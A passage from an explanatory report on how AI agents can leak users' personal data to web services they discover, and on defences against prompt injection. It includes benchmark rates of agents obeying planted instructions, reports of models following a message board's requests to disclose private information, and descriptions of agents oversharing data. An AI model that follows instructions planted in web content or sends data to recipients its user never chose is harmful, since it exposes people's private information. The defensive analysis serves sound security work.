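These measures would help in the dental case, but each has a gap. The quote page is relevant to the task, so a relevance rule would let the agent use it. An agent that sends only what a tool requires still needs a way to judge whether those requirements are justified, because the site's developer decides which parameters are required.

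Google also tells agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or a read-only label indicates otherwise, but the site supplies both the description and the label. According to the agent-browser documentation, restricting an agent to certain domains does not stop a page from giving a false description of what a tool does.

A tool can expose private data even when its read-only label is accurate. In its companion guide for websites, updated in September 2026, Google notes that a tool that only retrieves a user's favourite products can still reveal information about the user to another site. Data can also leak through the inputs. An insurance price lookup may change nothing on the insurer's site, but the operator still receives everything the agent enters.

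### What happens after the data is sent

Once a server has received a user's details, its operator has a copy that the agent cannot delete. Canceling the task, erasing the conversation or no longer using the agent does not affect that copy. The user can ask the operator to delete it, but would have difficulty checking that the operator did.

One threat Li and Xu list is a company that provides the service correctly but keeps the data it receives for profiling, resale or surveillance. The user gets her dental quote and sees no sign that anything is wrong. They also consider a company that combines the data an agent sends to several tools. One tool might receive a postcode and a date of birth, and another a search for a clinic, which together reveal more than either does alone. Li and Xu describe these as threats to guard against and do not measure how often they occur.

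A developer who chooses a supplier in advance can negotiate a contract that limits how long the supplier keeps data and bans reselling it. Nobody has negotiated one with a service the agent has just found. The site may publish a privacy policy, but the operator wrote it and the user probably has not read it. Data protection law may still apply without a contract, but while it gives the user some protection against an honest company, it gives much less against an operator who hides their identity or is out of a regulator's reach.

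An honest company can also expose data by accident. SD Times reports that a bug in the MCP server of Asana, which makes work-management software, let organisations see other organisations' data. Asana's customers had chosen a well-known supplier, and the user would have even less reason to expect good security from an unknown quote service. A leak could harm her about as much as a theft.

A service can also change after someone has judged it safe. Its owner may sell the company or let the web address lapse, and the operator can change what the server does with data without changing the description. *Known Security Issues With WebMCP*, a developers' list of problems with an early version, notes that malicious tools may appear after the user first connects to a site, and recommends warning the user when new tools appear. That would catch an added tool, but not a change in how the operator uses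 data. An agent that saves an endpoint for later use relies on a judgement that may be out of date.

### What data protection authorities have said

Data protection authorities in Britain and Spain both addressed AI agents in early 2026. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report in January, which it explicitly did not intend as guidance, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The ICO's examples of poorly implemented systems include agents that have no clear purpose, agents connected to databases they do not need, and agents with no controls on the further sharing of information. The dental agent would fall into the last group because its developer gave it a tool that can send anything to any address.

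According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the ICO also warned that people cannot always see how information moves between agents and tools, which makes it harder for them to exercise their legal rights. For example, a user cannot ask a company to delete her dental history if she does not know the company has it.

In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published more detailed guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, for organisations that use agents to handle personal data. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The law generally requires a contract between them.

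The AEPD expects controllers to review where an agent's data goes and to determine the legal role of each outside company that receives it, according to the law firm Freshfields. Controllers must also design and document these data flows, according to *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman. Inside Privacy reports that, in the AEPD's view, the GDPR's rules on who is responsible still apply when an organisation uses an agent. An organisation therefore could not escape its duties by saying that the agent chose the recipient.

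These duties are hard to meet when an agent discovers a service during a task. An organisation cannot determine a recipient's legal role or sign a contract with it beforehand if it learns of the recipient only after the agent has sent the data. If an insurance broker ran the dental agent for its customers, it would probably have to approve possible recipients in advance or make the agent stop before contacting a new one. Responsibility is less clear if the user runs the agent herself. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so she would probably not be a controller. The responsibility of the agent's supplier would depend on how far it decides what happens to her data.

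## Training models to ignore instructions in web content

Data protection law can hold an organisation responsible for its agent, but whether the agent follows instructions on a web page during a task depends on the model. Developers therefore train models to ignore instructions from third parties, and add software that marks or screens web text. The newest models resist the great majority of planted instructions in their developers' tests. Those tests provide much less evidence about how models respond when a quote service politely asks for a customer's details.

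### Ranking instructions by source

The basic method is to teach a model that an instruction's rank depends on who wrote it. Researchers at OpenAI described this in 2024 under the name instruction hierarchy, and the company's later chain of command applies the same idea. The training works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers generate conversations in which lower-ranked text, such as a search result, contains an instruction.
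2. They separate instructions that conflict with the developer's or user's wishes from those that fit them.
3. Where there is a conflict, the model learns to answer as though the instruction were absent. Otherwise it learns to follow the instruction.
4. The researchers repeat this over many examples, so that the model also applies the ranking to text it has not seen before.

Agents need some lower-ranked instructions, such as a delivery company's documentation, so the method works only when the model can recognise a conflict.

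OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, uses "instruction hierarchy" for tests in which a user tries to override the developer. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on these tests, but they do not cover web pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.

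### Training on simulated attacks

Examples written in advance cover only the attacks their authors thought of. In adversarial training, a second model searches for attacks that still work. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, describes an attacker that OpenAI built to test the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, the same reward-based method that produced ContextLeak's tool descriptions. Combined with adversarial training, the process looks like this:

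1. The attacker writes text for a page or email that the agent will read.
2. A simulation shows how the agent would respond.
3. The attacker revises the text in light of the response and tries again.
4. Developers train the agent's model to resist the attacks that worked, then repeat the search.

OpenAI reported that its attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps and found strategies its human testers had missed. For Astra, OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red and tried to preserve the model's ability to finish legitimate tasks. Otherwise, a model could score well by refusing to act on anything it read.

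An experiment by Hofer and colleagues shows that attackers do better when they can learn from their target. The experiment used AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tools and has a program check whether, for example, an email really went out. In the most effective method, one model wrote an injection, another scored the agent's response from 1 to 10, and the first used the score to improve the injection. This method succeeded 45.2% of the time against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and about 5% of the time against GPT-5. Attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the 5% figure is out of date, but the experiment shows why testing a model with attacks tuned on other models can make it look safer than it is. More generally, defences tested on fixed attacks do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

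A related weakness of adversarial training is that a model may learn one attacker's habits without learning to resist other attackers. OpenAI took half the prompts in its jailbreak tests from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It does not report using a separate attacker in its own prompt injection test, which also uses GPT-Red.

### Marking and screening web text

Developers can also alter web text before the model reads it. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted text. For example, developers might insert a special character between all the words of a fetched page and tell the model never to treat text marked this way as a command. Because the mark runs through the whole text, while ordinary role markers appear only at the edges of a tool's result, the model is less likely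 to mistake a planted sentence for the user's own. However, it may still follow instructions in marked text.

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that sorts text into categories such as safe and suspicious. It can read a page before the agent does, and the surrounding software can then remove any suspicious text, warn the agent or stop the task. Some classifiers, called probes, look for signs of an injection in the agent model's internal activity. Others check the agent's planned actions.

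Anthropic measured the effect of such safeguards on its Chrome extension, which lets Claude operate the browser. An automated attacker tried and combined techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the share of all attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
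| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Anthropic has since replaced these models, but few published results separate the effect of the model from that of its safeguards so clearly. The improved safeguards made a bigger difference than the choice of model, and with them on, the other models performed almost as well as the best one. A result for a product with safeguards on is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would perform in another company's agent, which may lack them.

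### The case for training

Developers want protection that requires no extra effort from users. A well-trained agent keeps all its tools and doesn't interrupt its user, who does not need to know what prompt injection is. Nolan quotes OpenAI's aim that people should "be able to trust a ChatGPT agent". In the Astra card, OpenAI calls the model's alignment (its tendency to act as intended) the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer.

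Users also get the benefit of this training whenever a developer replaces a model. Improvements reach cheap models too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in coding and computer-use tests with adaptive attackers.

A new release does not always improve robustness, however. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on an outside benchmark. The smaller versions were less robust than Sol.

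### Results for the newest models

That benchmark comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. For the benchmark OpenAI used, Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its early 2026 competitions. The attacks cover coding, computer use and other tools, and are meant to cause harmful actions such as data theft or unauthorised payments. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on one of Gray Swan's competitions, which focused on indirect prompt injection, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

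The benchmark allows repeated attempts but draws them from a fixed collection, so the attacks do not adapt to the model being tested. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic's figures come from its system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Anthropic's figures, July 2026 | OpenAI's figures, September 2026 |
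|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |

OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. The two developers' figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by seven percentage points, perhaps because they used different selections of attacks or different settings, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable. Sol can serve as a rough common baseline. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's figures, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's in OpenAI's. Opus 5 probably has the lower rate, but the margin is uncertain.

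Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant overall. Opus 5's figures are therefore a reasonable guide to the most success an attacker could expect against Opus 5.5 in the same tests. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. According to Help Net Security, most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical programs from the screen.

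OpenAI also ran its own test of indirect injection with automated attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of them, up from 96.23%. This is an average over single attacks, so it looks better than a figure that allows 15 attempts. In another test, OpenAI left a simulated message board for agents to find during a browsing task. Its messages encouraged agents to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of trials, while Astra used the board in 27% of trials but never followed the instructions.

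*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, from The Decoder, reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic ran these tests with Auto Mode on, a setting that scans incoming text and checks planned actions. The previous model, Opus 4.8, failed 31.5% of the time in browser tests without safeguards, according to VentureBeat, so the drop to zero reflects the safeguards as well as the newer model. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of independent cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

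An agent's resistance to prompt injection also depends on the kind of program it operates. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards, but that a single attempt in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. One overall score can hide differences this large, and some developers publish no score at all. VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from spring 2026 lists no prompt injection results from Google for its Gemini 3 models.

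### Whether anyone can fully solve the problem

When OpenAI announced improved defences for Atlas in December 2025, it wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expected to keep lowering the risk. Nolan quotes critics who doubt that this is enough. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, argued that automated attack-hunting catches obvious failures but does not fix the underlying weakness, because the model's behaviour remains probabilistic and nobody has set clear limits on whose instructions it should obey.

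The results since then support OpenAI's optimism about lowering the risk and don't contradict its prediction. Astra still failed in 8.5% of cases when an attacker had 15 attempts from a fixed collection. Opus 5's perfect browser score would challenge the prediction more strongly if outsiders who could adapt their attacks had reproduced it. Security engineers usually want more than a low average failure rate, because an attacker chooses the cases where a defence is weakest.

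### Low rates over many encounters

A small chance of failure grows with repetition. Suppose an agent meets hostile pages n times and each has the same probability p of succeeding. The agent resists one page with probability 1 − p, and all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per hostile page | 10 encounters | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters |
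|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

The formula assumes that encounters are independent, so the result of one does not change the chance in the next. Published tests show how far repeated attempts on the same scenarios depart from that assumption. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan results for an older model after different numbers of attempts, and the figures for Opus 5 and Opus 4.6 allow the same comparison.

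| Test | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the risk here, by a large margin when there are many attempts, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. If attacks succeeded 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, the average would be 1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, an attacker would have succeeded in about 43% of them rather than the 63% the formula predicts, because more attempts don't help where attacks never work. Safeguards lower the maximum success rate further, but Opus 4.6 with safeguards still failed in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt.

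The formula's assumption fits better when an agent meets unrelated pages during unrelated tasks, because each encounter is a new draw from easy and hard cases. If the agent keeps meeting copies of one page, the results will be strongly correlated, and the agent may resist every copy or follow nearly every one.

An agent would also have to visit far more than a hundred pages to encounter a hundred hostile ones. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, an agent opening pages at random would need to open about 12 million to encounter a hundred injections of any kind, most of them harmless to the user. The true figure could be much lower, but most individuals would still take a long time to reach a hundred hostile encounters.

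Developers have to consider all their users together. If agents running on one model encountered a million hostile pages, a 0.2% attack success rate would produce about 2,000 successful attacks. This expected number is the number of pages multiplied by the success rate, whether or not the attacks are independent.

### Offers that fit the user's task

An agent's low rate of obeying planted commands is weak evidence that it will handle an advertised service properly. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment almost never obeyed hidden commands, but planted pages that cited one another often persuaded them to recommend a brand.

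Gray Swan's benchmark is probably more informative than a test of only override commands, because competitors can write whatever works and some are likely to use plausible stories. But its attacks try to get the model to do things like steal data or destroy files, and a model may refuse because it recognises that the action itself is harmful. The dental quote service asks for details that an honest insurer might also want, so its request looks much less suspicious.

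The training method has the same difficulty, because the line on the quote page appears to help with the user's request. A model has to detect that the user chose neither the recipient nor the details it would receive. A classifier that reads only the page cannot detect this, because what the user permitted is in the conversation.

In a test closer to this problem, OpenAI gave models tasks in realistic email, browsing, sales and project-management programs. The tasks included ambiguous instructions, easily confused files or contacts, and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a written set of rules for when the model must stop and ask the user.

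| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Astra improved greatly on its predecessor but still leaked data in 4.5% of these tests with the policy in place, about twenty times its 0.21% failure rate against planted instructions. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult and they do not represent everyday use. Still, they show that a model can resist almost every planted instruction and yet send data where it should not when the user's wishes are unclear. The policy reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions but made no evident difference to its data leaks.

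A better test for advertised services would show an agent the same offer under different requests. In one version, the user has chosen the service and agreed to send the listed details, so the agent should submit the form. In another, she has asked only for a price comparison, so the agent should not submit it. A model could not pass this test by refusing everything or by filling in every form. Astra's confirmation policy could help in the second case, but it relies on the model to detect that it needs permission, unlike a limit that software enforces outside the model.

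## Rules that stop web content from choosing actions and recipients

Developers can also put limits in the software around a model that still apply when the model follows instructions planted in a web page. OpenAI argued for this approach in March 2026. It reasoned that if the most effective attacks resemble social engineering, no filter will catch all of them, so developers should build systems in which a successful attack does little damage.

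OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so its software caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails regardless of what the worker believes. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the agent's position would work under, and to build those.

### Sources and sinks

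OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from software security, to decide where the limits belong. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attack needs a path from a source to a sink. In the dental insurance example, the quote page is the source, and the tool that can send a request to any address is the sink.

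A search agent has to read untrusted web pages, so developers cannot remove the source of injected instructions. They have more control over the sinks, the actions through which those instructions can cause harm. OpenAI's goal is for agents never to silently take a dangerous action or transmit sensitive information.

Most attacks that OpenAI sees being developed against ChatGPT try to make it send secret information from the conversation to a third party. In most cases OpenAI knows of, the model refuses because of its training. For the others, OpenAI designed a safeguard called Safe Url to detect when ChatGPT is about to send such information. Safe Url then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells ChatGPT to find another way to proceed.

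### Opening only addresses that are already public

An agent can leak data just by opening a web address that contains it, as in Rall and colleagues' experiment with company secrets. A list of approved sites is not enough to prevent this, for two reasons given in OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a check on the first address can miss the real destination. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, so people learn to click through them. PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity got past such a list.

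OpenAI's rule applies to the exact address instead of the site:

1. A web crawler records addresses that it finds on public pages. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent can open it.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

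The reasoning is that an address the crawler found independently of any conversation is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that ChatGPT appears to treat an address typed by the user as safe for that chat. According to the same post, small leaks remain possible because an agent's choice among public addresses can reveal something, and a safeguard protects only the products whose developers adopt it. An earlier version, the post reports, was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

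### Opening only addresses from the user or a search

Anthropic's web fetch tool limits which addresses Claude can open, based on how they entered the conversation. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web fetch tool* (June 2026), Claude could open addresses supplied by the user, returned by a search or by the developer's own tools, or found in a page it had already fetched, but not addresses it had composed itself. Willison reported in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (July 2026) that a researcher had found a way to leak personal details through links in fetched pages, and that Anthropic had since stopped the tool from following such links.

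The change may not cover every product. An August Japanese edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* still lists addresses from earlier fetched pages as permitted, although the translation may be out of date. Anthropic also acknowledges that some risk remains and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data, and the dental agent meets neither condition.

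The table applies both rules to the dental agent.

| What the agent tries to do | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open the quote page, which is publicly listed | Allowed if the crawler has recorded it | Allowed if a search returned it |
| Open an honest insurer's new page, found by search but not yet crawled | Blocked or shown to the user | Allowed |
| Open an address with the user's details added | Blocked or shown to the user | Blocked |
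| Submit the user's details in a form | Not covered by OpenAI's guarantee | Impossible with the fetch tool, but not with other tools |

Both rules let the agent open the quote page, which is reasonable because visiting it reveals nothing about the user's teeth. But a public listing is no evidence that a service is honest, and OpenAI does not claim that pages that pass its check are trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

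Web forms expose a larger gap because they usually send their contents in the body of a request, separately from the address. The address can be public and the same for every customer, while the body holds the user's name and dental history. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address when an agent fetches something. It says Safe Url also covers page visits, bookmarks and searches in some of its products, but doesn't mention submitted forms. Anthropic's tool only retrieves pages, so an agent can't use it to submit a form. But the dental agent's developer gave the agent a separate tool for sending requests, which Anthropic's rule doesn't govern.

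### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control can cover forms as well as addresses because it tracks the data itself. Software gives every value a label that records where it came from, and checks the labels before each tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, traces the approach to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work on computer security. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

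A label in FIDES has two parts. One marks a value as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines values x and y, the result is untrusted if either of them is. Only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(x and y combined) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, if Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

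Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its context a model used to write a sentence, so FIDES assumes the model used everything and gives the output the combined label of all the text the model read. This rule alone would make everything an agent writes after reading one untrusted page untrusted too. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted or private results in variables and shows the model only the variables' names. A second model with no tools can read the contents and extract facts into new variables.

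The pseudocode below simplifies this method. It uses the policy from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper mostly by the same Microsoft group.

```
context = developer's instructions + user's request
context_label = trusted, readable by anyone

repeat:
    action = model's next step, given context
    if action is a final answer:
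        show it to the user and stop

    if action is "read variable v":
        add the contents of v to context
        context_label = combine(context_label, label of v)
        continue

    replace variable names in the call with their values and labels
    give every other argument the context_label

    if the tool sends data to someone:
        ok = (context and recipient are both trusted)
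             or (recipient may read all the data)
    else if the tool pays, deletes or changes something:
        ok = (context and all arguments are trusted)
    else:
        ok = true

    if not ok:
        refuse the call, or ask the user
        if the user has not approved it: continue

    result = run the tool
    result_label = combine(labels of the call, its arguments
                           and the data the tool read)
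    if result_label is more restrictive than context_label:
        store result in a new variable, add only its name to context
    else:
        add result to context
```

The system therefore allows private data to be sent in two cases. Either the recipient already has permission to read it, or a trusted source, such as the user, chose the recipient and nothing untrusted influenced the decision. In the second case, the system treats the disclosure as intentional.

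### The insurance search, step by step

In the dental example, the user's profile is trusted, but only she may read it. Her agent's developer chose the search engine, so the agent can trust it as a recipient.

| Step | Proposed action | Relevant labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the user's profile | Trusted, private | Stored as `profile` |
| 2 | Search for "dental insurance quotes" | Request and search engine both trusted | Allowed, and the untrusted results go into `results` |
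| 3 | Open the quote page at an address in `results` | Address untrusted, but public | Allowed, and the text goes into `page` |
| 4 | Have the second model extract the service's name, endpoint and required details | Untrusted, public | Allowed, and each fact goes into its own variable |
| 5 | Send `profile` to `endpoint` | Recipient untrusted and not allowed to read the profile | Refused, or held for the user |
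| 6 | Tell the user about the service and the details it wants | The answer goes only to her | Allowed |

At step 5, the main model hasn't read the planted line. It might still treat the profile as necessary for a quote and propose to send it, and the experiments on oversharing suggest that agents make such mistakes without an attack. If the model does open `page` and follows the line, its context becomes untrusted and the software still refuses the call. The software never has to determine whether the page is hostile.

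If the user had instead named the insurer, given its address and asked the agent to send her profile there, the software would have treated the recipient as trusted and let the agent submit the same form with the same five details.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. It builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another handles untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the system, describes how CaMeL works:

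1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model reads any untrusted text and extracts values from it. It cannot send instructions back to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.
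5. Before every tool call, a policy check on the arguments and their labels returns "allow" or "deny".

A planted line cannot add a step to the plan, but it can corrupt the values that the quarantined model extracts. If the plan is to email a quote to the user, for instance, a hostile page might still supply a different email address. The labels and policies are meant to catch such substitutions.

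*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which limits what an agent's software can reach. A sandbox that permits email cannot distinguish an email the user asked for from a plausible one caused by a planted page, whereas CaMeL checks where the contents came from. The paper also criticises the use of Python for plans, because some features of the language make programs hard to analyse before they run, which weakens any guarantee about where their data can go.

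According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan cannot change in response to tool results. FIDES lets the model read a variable and change its plan, but the software then restricts what the model can do.

Other researchers are trying to track influence more precisely than FIDES, which treats all of a model's output as tainted by everything the model read. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this is difficult because conventional tracking tools follow exact values through a computer's memory, while a model may paraphrase, summarise or translate an attacker's text. The text may also influence which tool the model picks without any of its words appearing in the call. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, reconstructs these influences after a run, so it can help explain a leak but can't stop it.

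*Agent-Sentry* (2026) blocks tool calls during the run if they do not resemble known legitimate runs. It also instructs the agent's model to state the source of every argument in a call. The record of sources therefore depends partly on what the model reports, and a model that a page has fooled might also misreport where an address came from. The system may also block an agent's first contact with an unfamiliar service, since that call is unlikely to resemble earlier legitimate runs.

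### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers who cannot track every value can restrict whole sessions instead. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

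If a task requires all three properties, the agent should work only under supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule also covers changes such as purchases. A payment account presumably counts as a sensitive system, so the agent in Zscaler's licence test had all three properties even though it held no private files.

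Two of Meta's hypothetical examples resemble the dental case. A travel assistant searches the web and has access to the user's private details, so Meta restricts its communication. It must ask a person to confirm any booking or payment, and it can open only web addresses that trusted sources returned. A research assistant can fill in forms and contact any web address, but it works in a browser without saved logins and has little private information beyond the user's prompt.

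Meta also allows an agent to switch between arrangements during a session if switching breaks the attack path. The dental agent could search the web without access to the user's profile, then lose its ability to communicate before it gets access to the profile. It could then fill in a form for her to send, but could not send it itself.

This rule is easier to apply than information-flow control because a developer only has to count capabilities. It is also cruder, because it treats sending a postcode the same as sending a full medical history. Meta notes that the rule doesn't prevent less severe results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer, and that a user may still approve a harmful action without reviewing it.

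### The cost in completed tasks

An agent that cannot act on what it reads will fail at some legitimate tasks. Kolluri and colleagues cite figures showing that systems such as FIDES and CaMeL complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that Hofer and colleagues also used.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo when they enforced suitable policies. Without policy checks, practical attacks still worked, so hiding text in variables was not enough. With no policies in force, the variables and other machinery lowered task completion by only 6.3% compared with a basic agent, so most of the loss under enforced policies appears to come from refusing actions. When both agents had to obey the policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

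Kolluri and colleagues argue that the 30% figure comes from an unfair comparison. Earlier tests required the protected agent to finish with no human help, but let the unprotected agent take any action without asking. In practice, many products ask the user to approve important actions, so an agent without information-flow control pays a cost in interruptions. They propose a measure that includes this cost:

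TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals each ÷ all tasks

The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo, including their own, Prudentia, which adds to FIDES by telling the model which policies apply so that it can take them into account when planning. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs. TCR stands for task completion rate, and TCR@0 is the share of tasks that an agent completes without asking anyone.

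| Agent | When it needs approval | Tasks completed without approval | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels | Actions that break a policy | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | Actions that break a policy | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | Actions that break a policy | 59.1% | About 17 |

Even the best agent failed about two fifths of the tasks when working on its own. With the newer o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES 75.7%, but Prudentia needed about half as many approvals (19.2 against 36.8). Both o4-mini and the earlier model are now old, and a stronger planner might fail fewer tasks. The approval counts come from runs without attacks, and the researchers assume that a person would approve every necessary action and stop every harmful one.

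In a second test, on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia blocked every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with each of four models. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the result shows how well the method can work when the agent does not need to read untrusted text.

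Task performance drops less when the checker is a language model. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a second model that approves or rejects each tool call without seeing the web content. This model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a cleaned record of earlier steps. If it rejects a call, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise the call. Attack success fell to 0.65%, and task performance fell by an average of 1.45%.

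This low attack rate is not guaranteed, because the checker can make mistakes and the agent carries out its revised call without a second check. Ying and colleagues wrote their attacks by hand and did not tune them against the checker. In their tests of indirect injection, six of the seven attack styles succeeded less than 4% of the time even with no defence. The checker may also do worse with an advertised service. It compares a call's recipient with the names in the user's request, but the dental user named nobody, and sending details to an insurer could look like a sensible way to get a quote.

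### What these rules prove

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose that d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secret values, and that g is a particular sequence of operations by the agent. Explicit secrecy requires that an outsider who sees only public values cannot tell the results apart:

if d₁ and d₂ look the same to the outsider, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too.

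This prevents the agent from copying the dental history into a form for an unapproved recipient, but the agent's choice of actions can still leak information. If the agent opened a page about gum disease only because of the user's history, the site's owner might infer her condition even though the agent sent none of her stored data. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would forbid most useful actions after an agent has read anything private.

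The practical protection also depends on several assumptions:

- **The labels are correct.** In the imitation GitLab and Reddit tests, Kolluri and colleagues marked users' posts as untrusted but trusted the sites' own buttons and text boxes. On the dental page, the stranger is the site's owner, so the buttons and form fields would need an untrusted label too.
- **The policies cover every way out.** A tool that a developer wrongly classes as harmless can still leak data.
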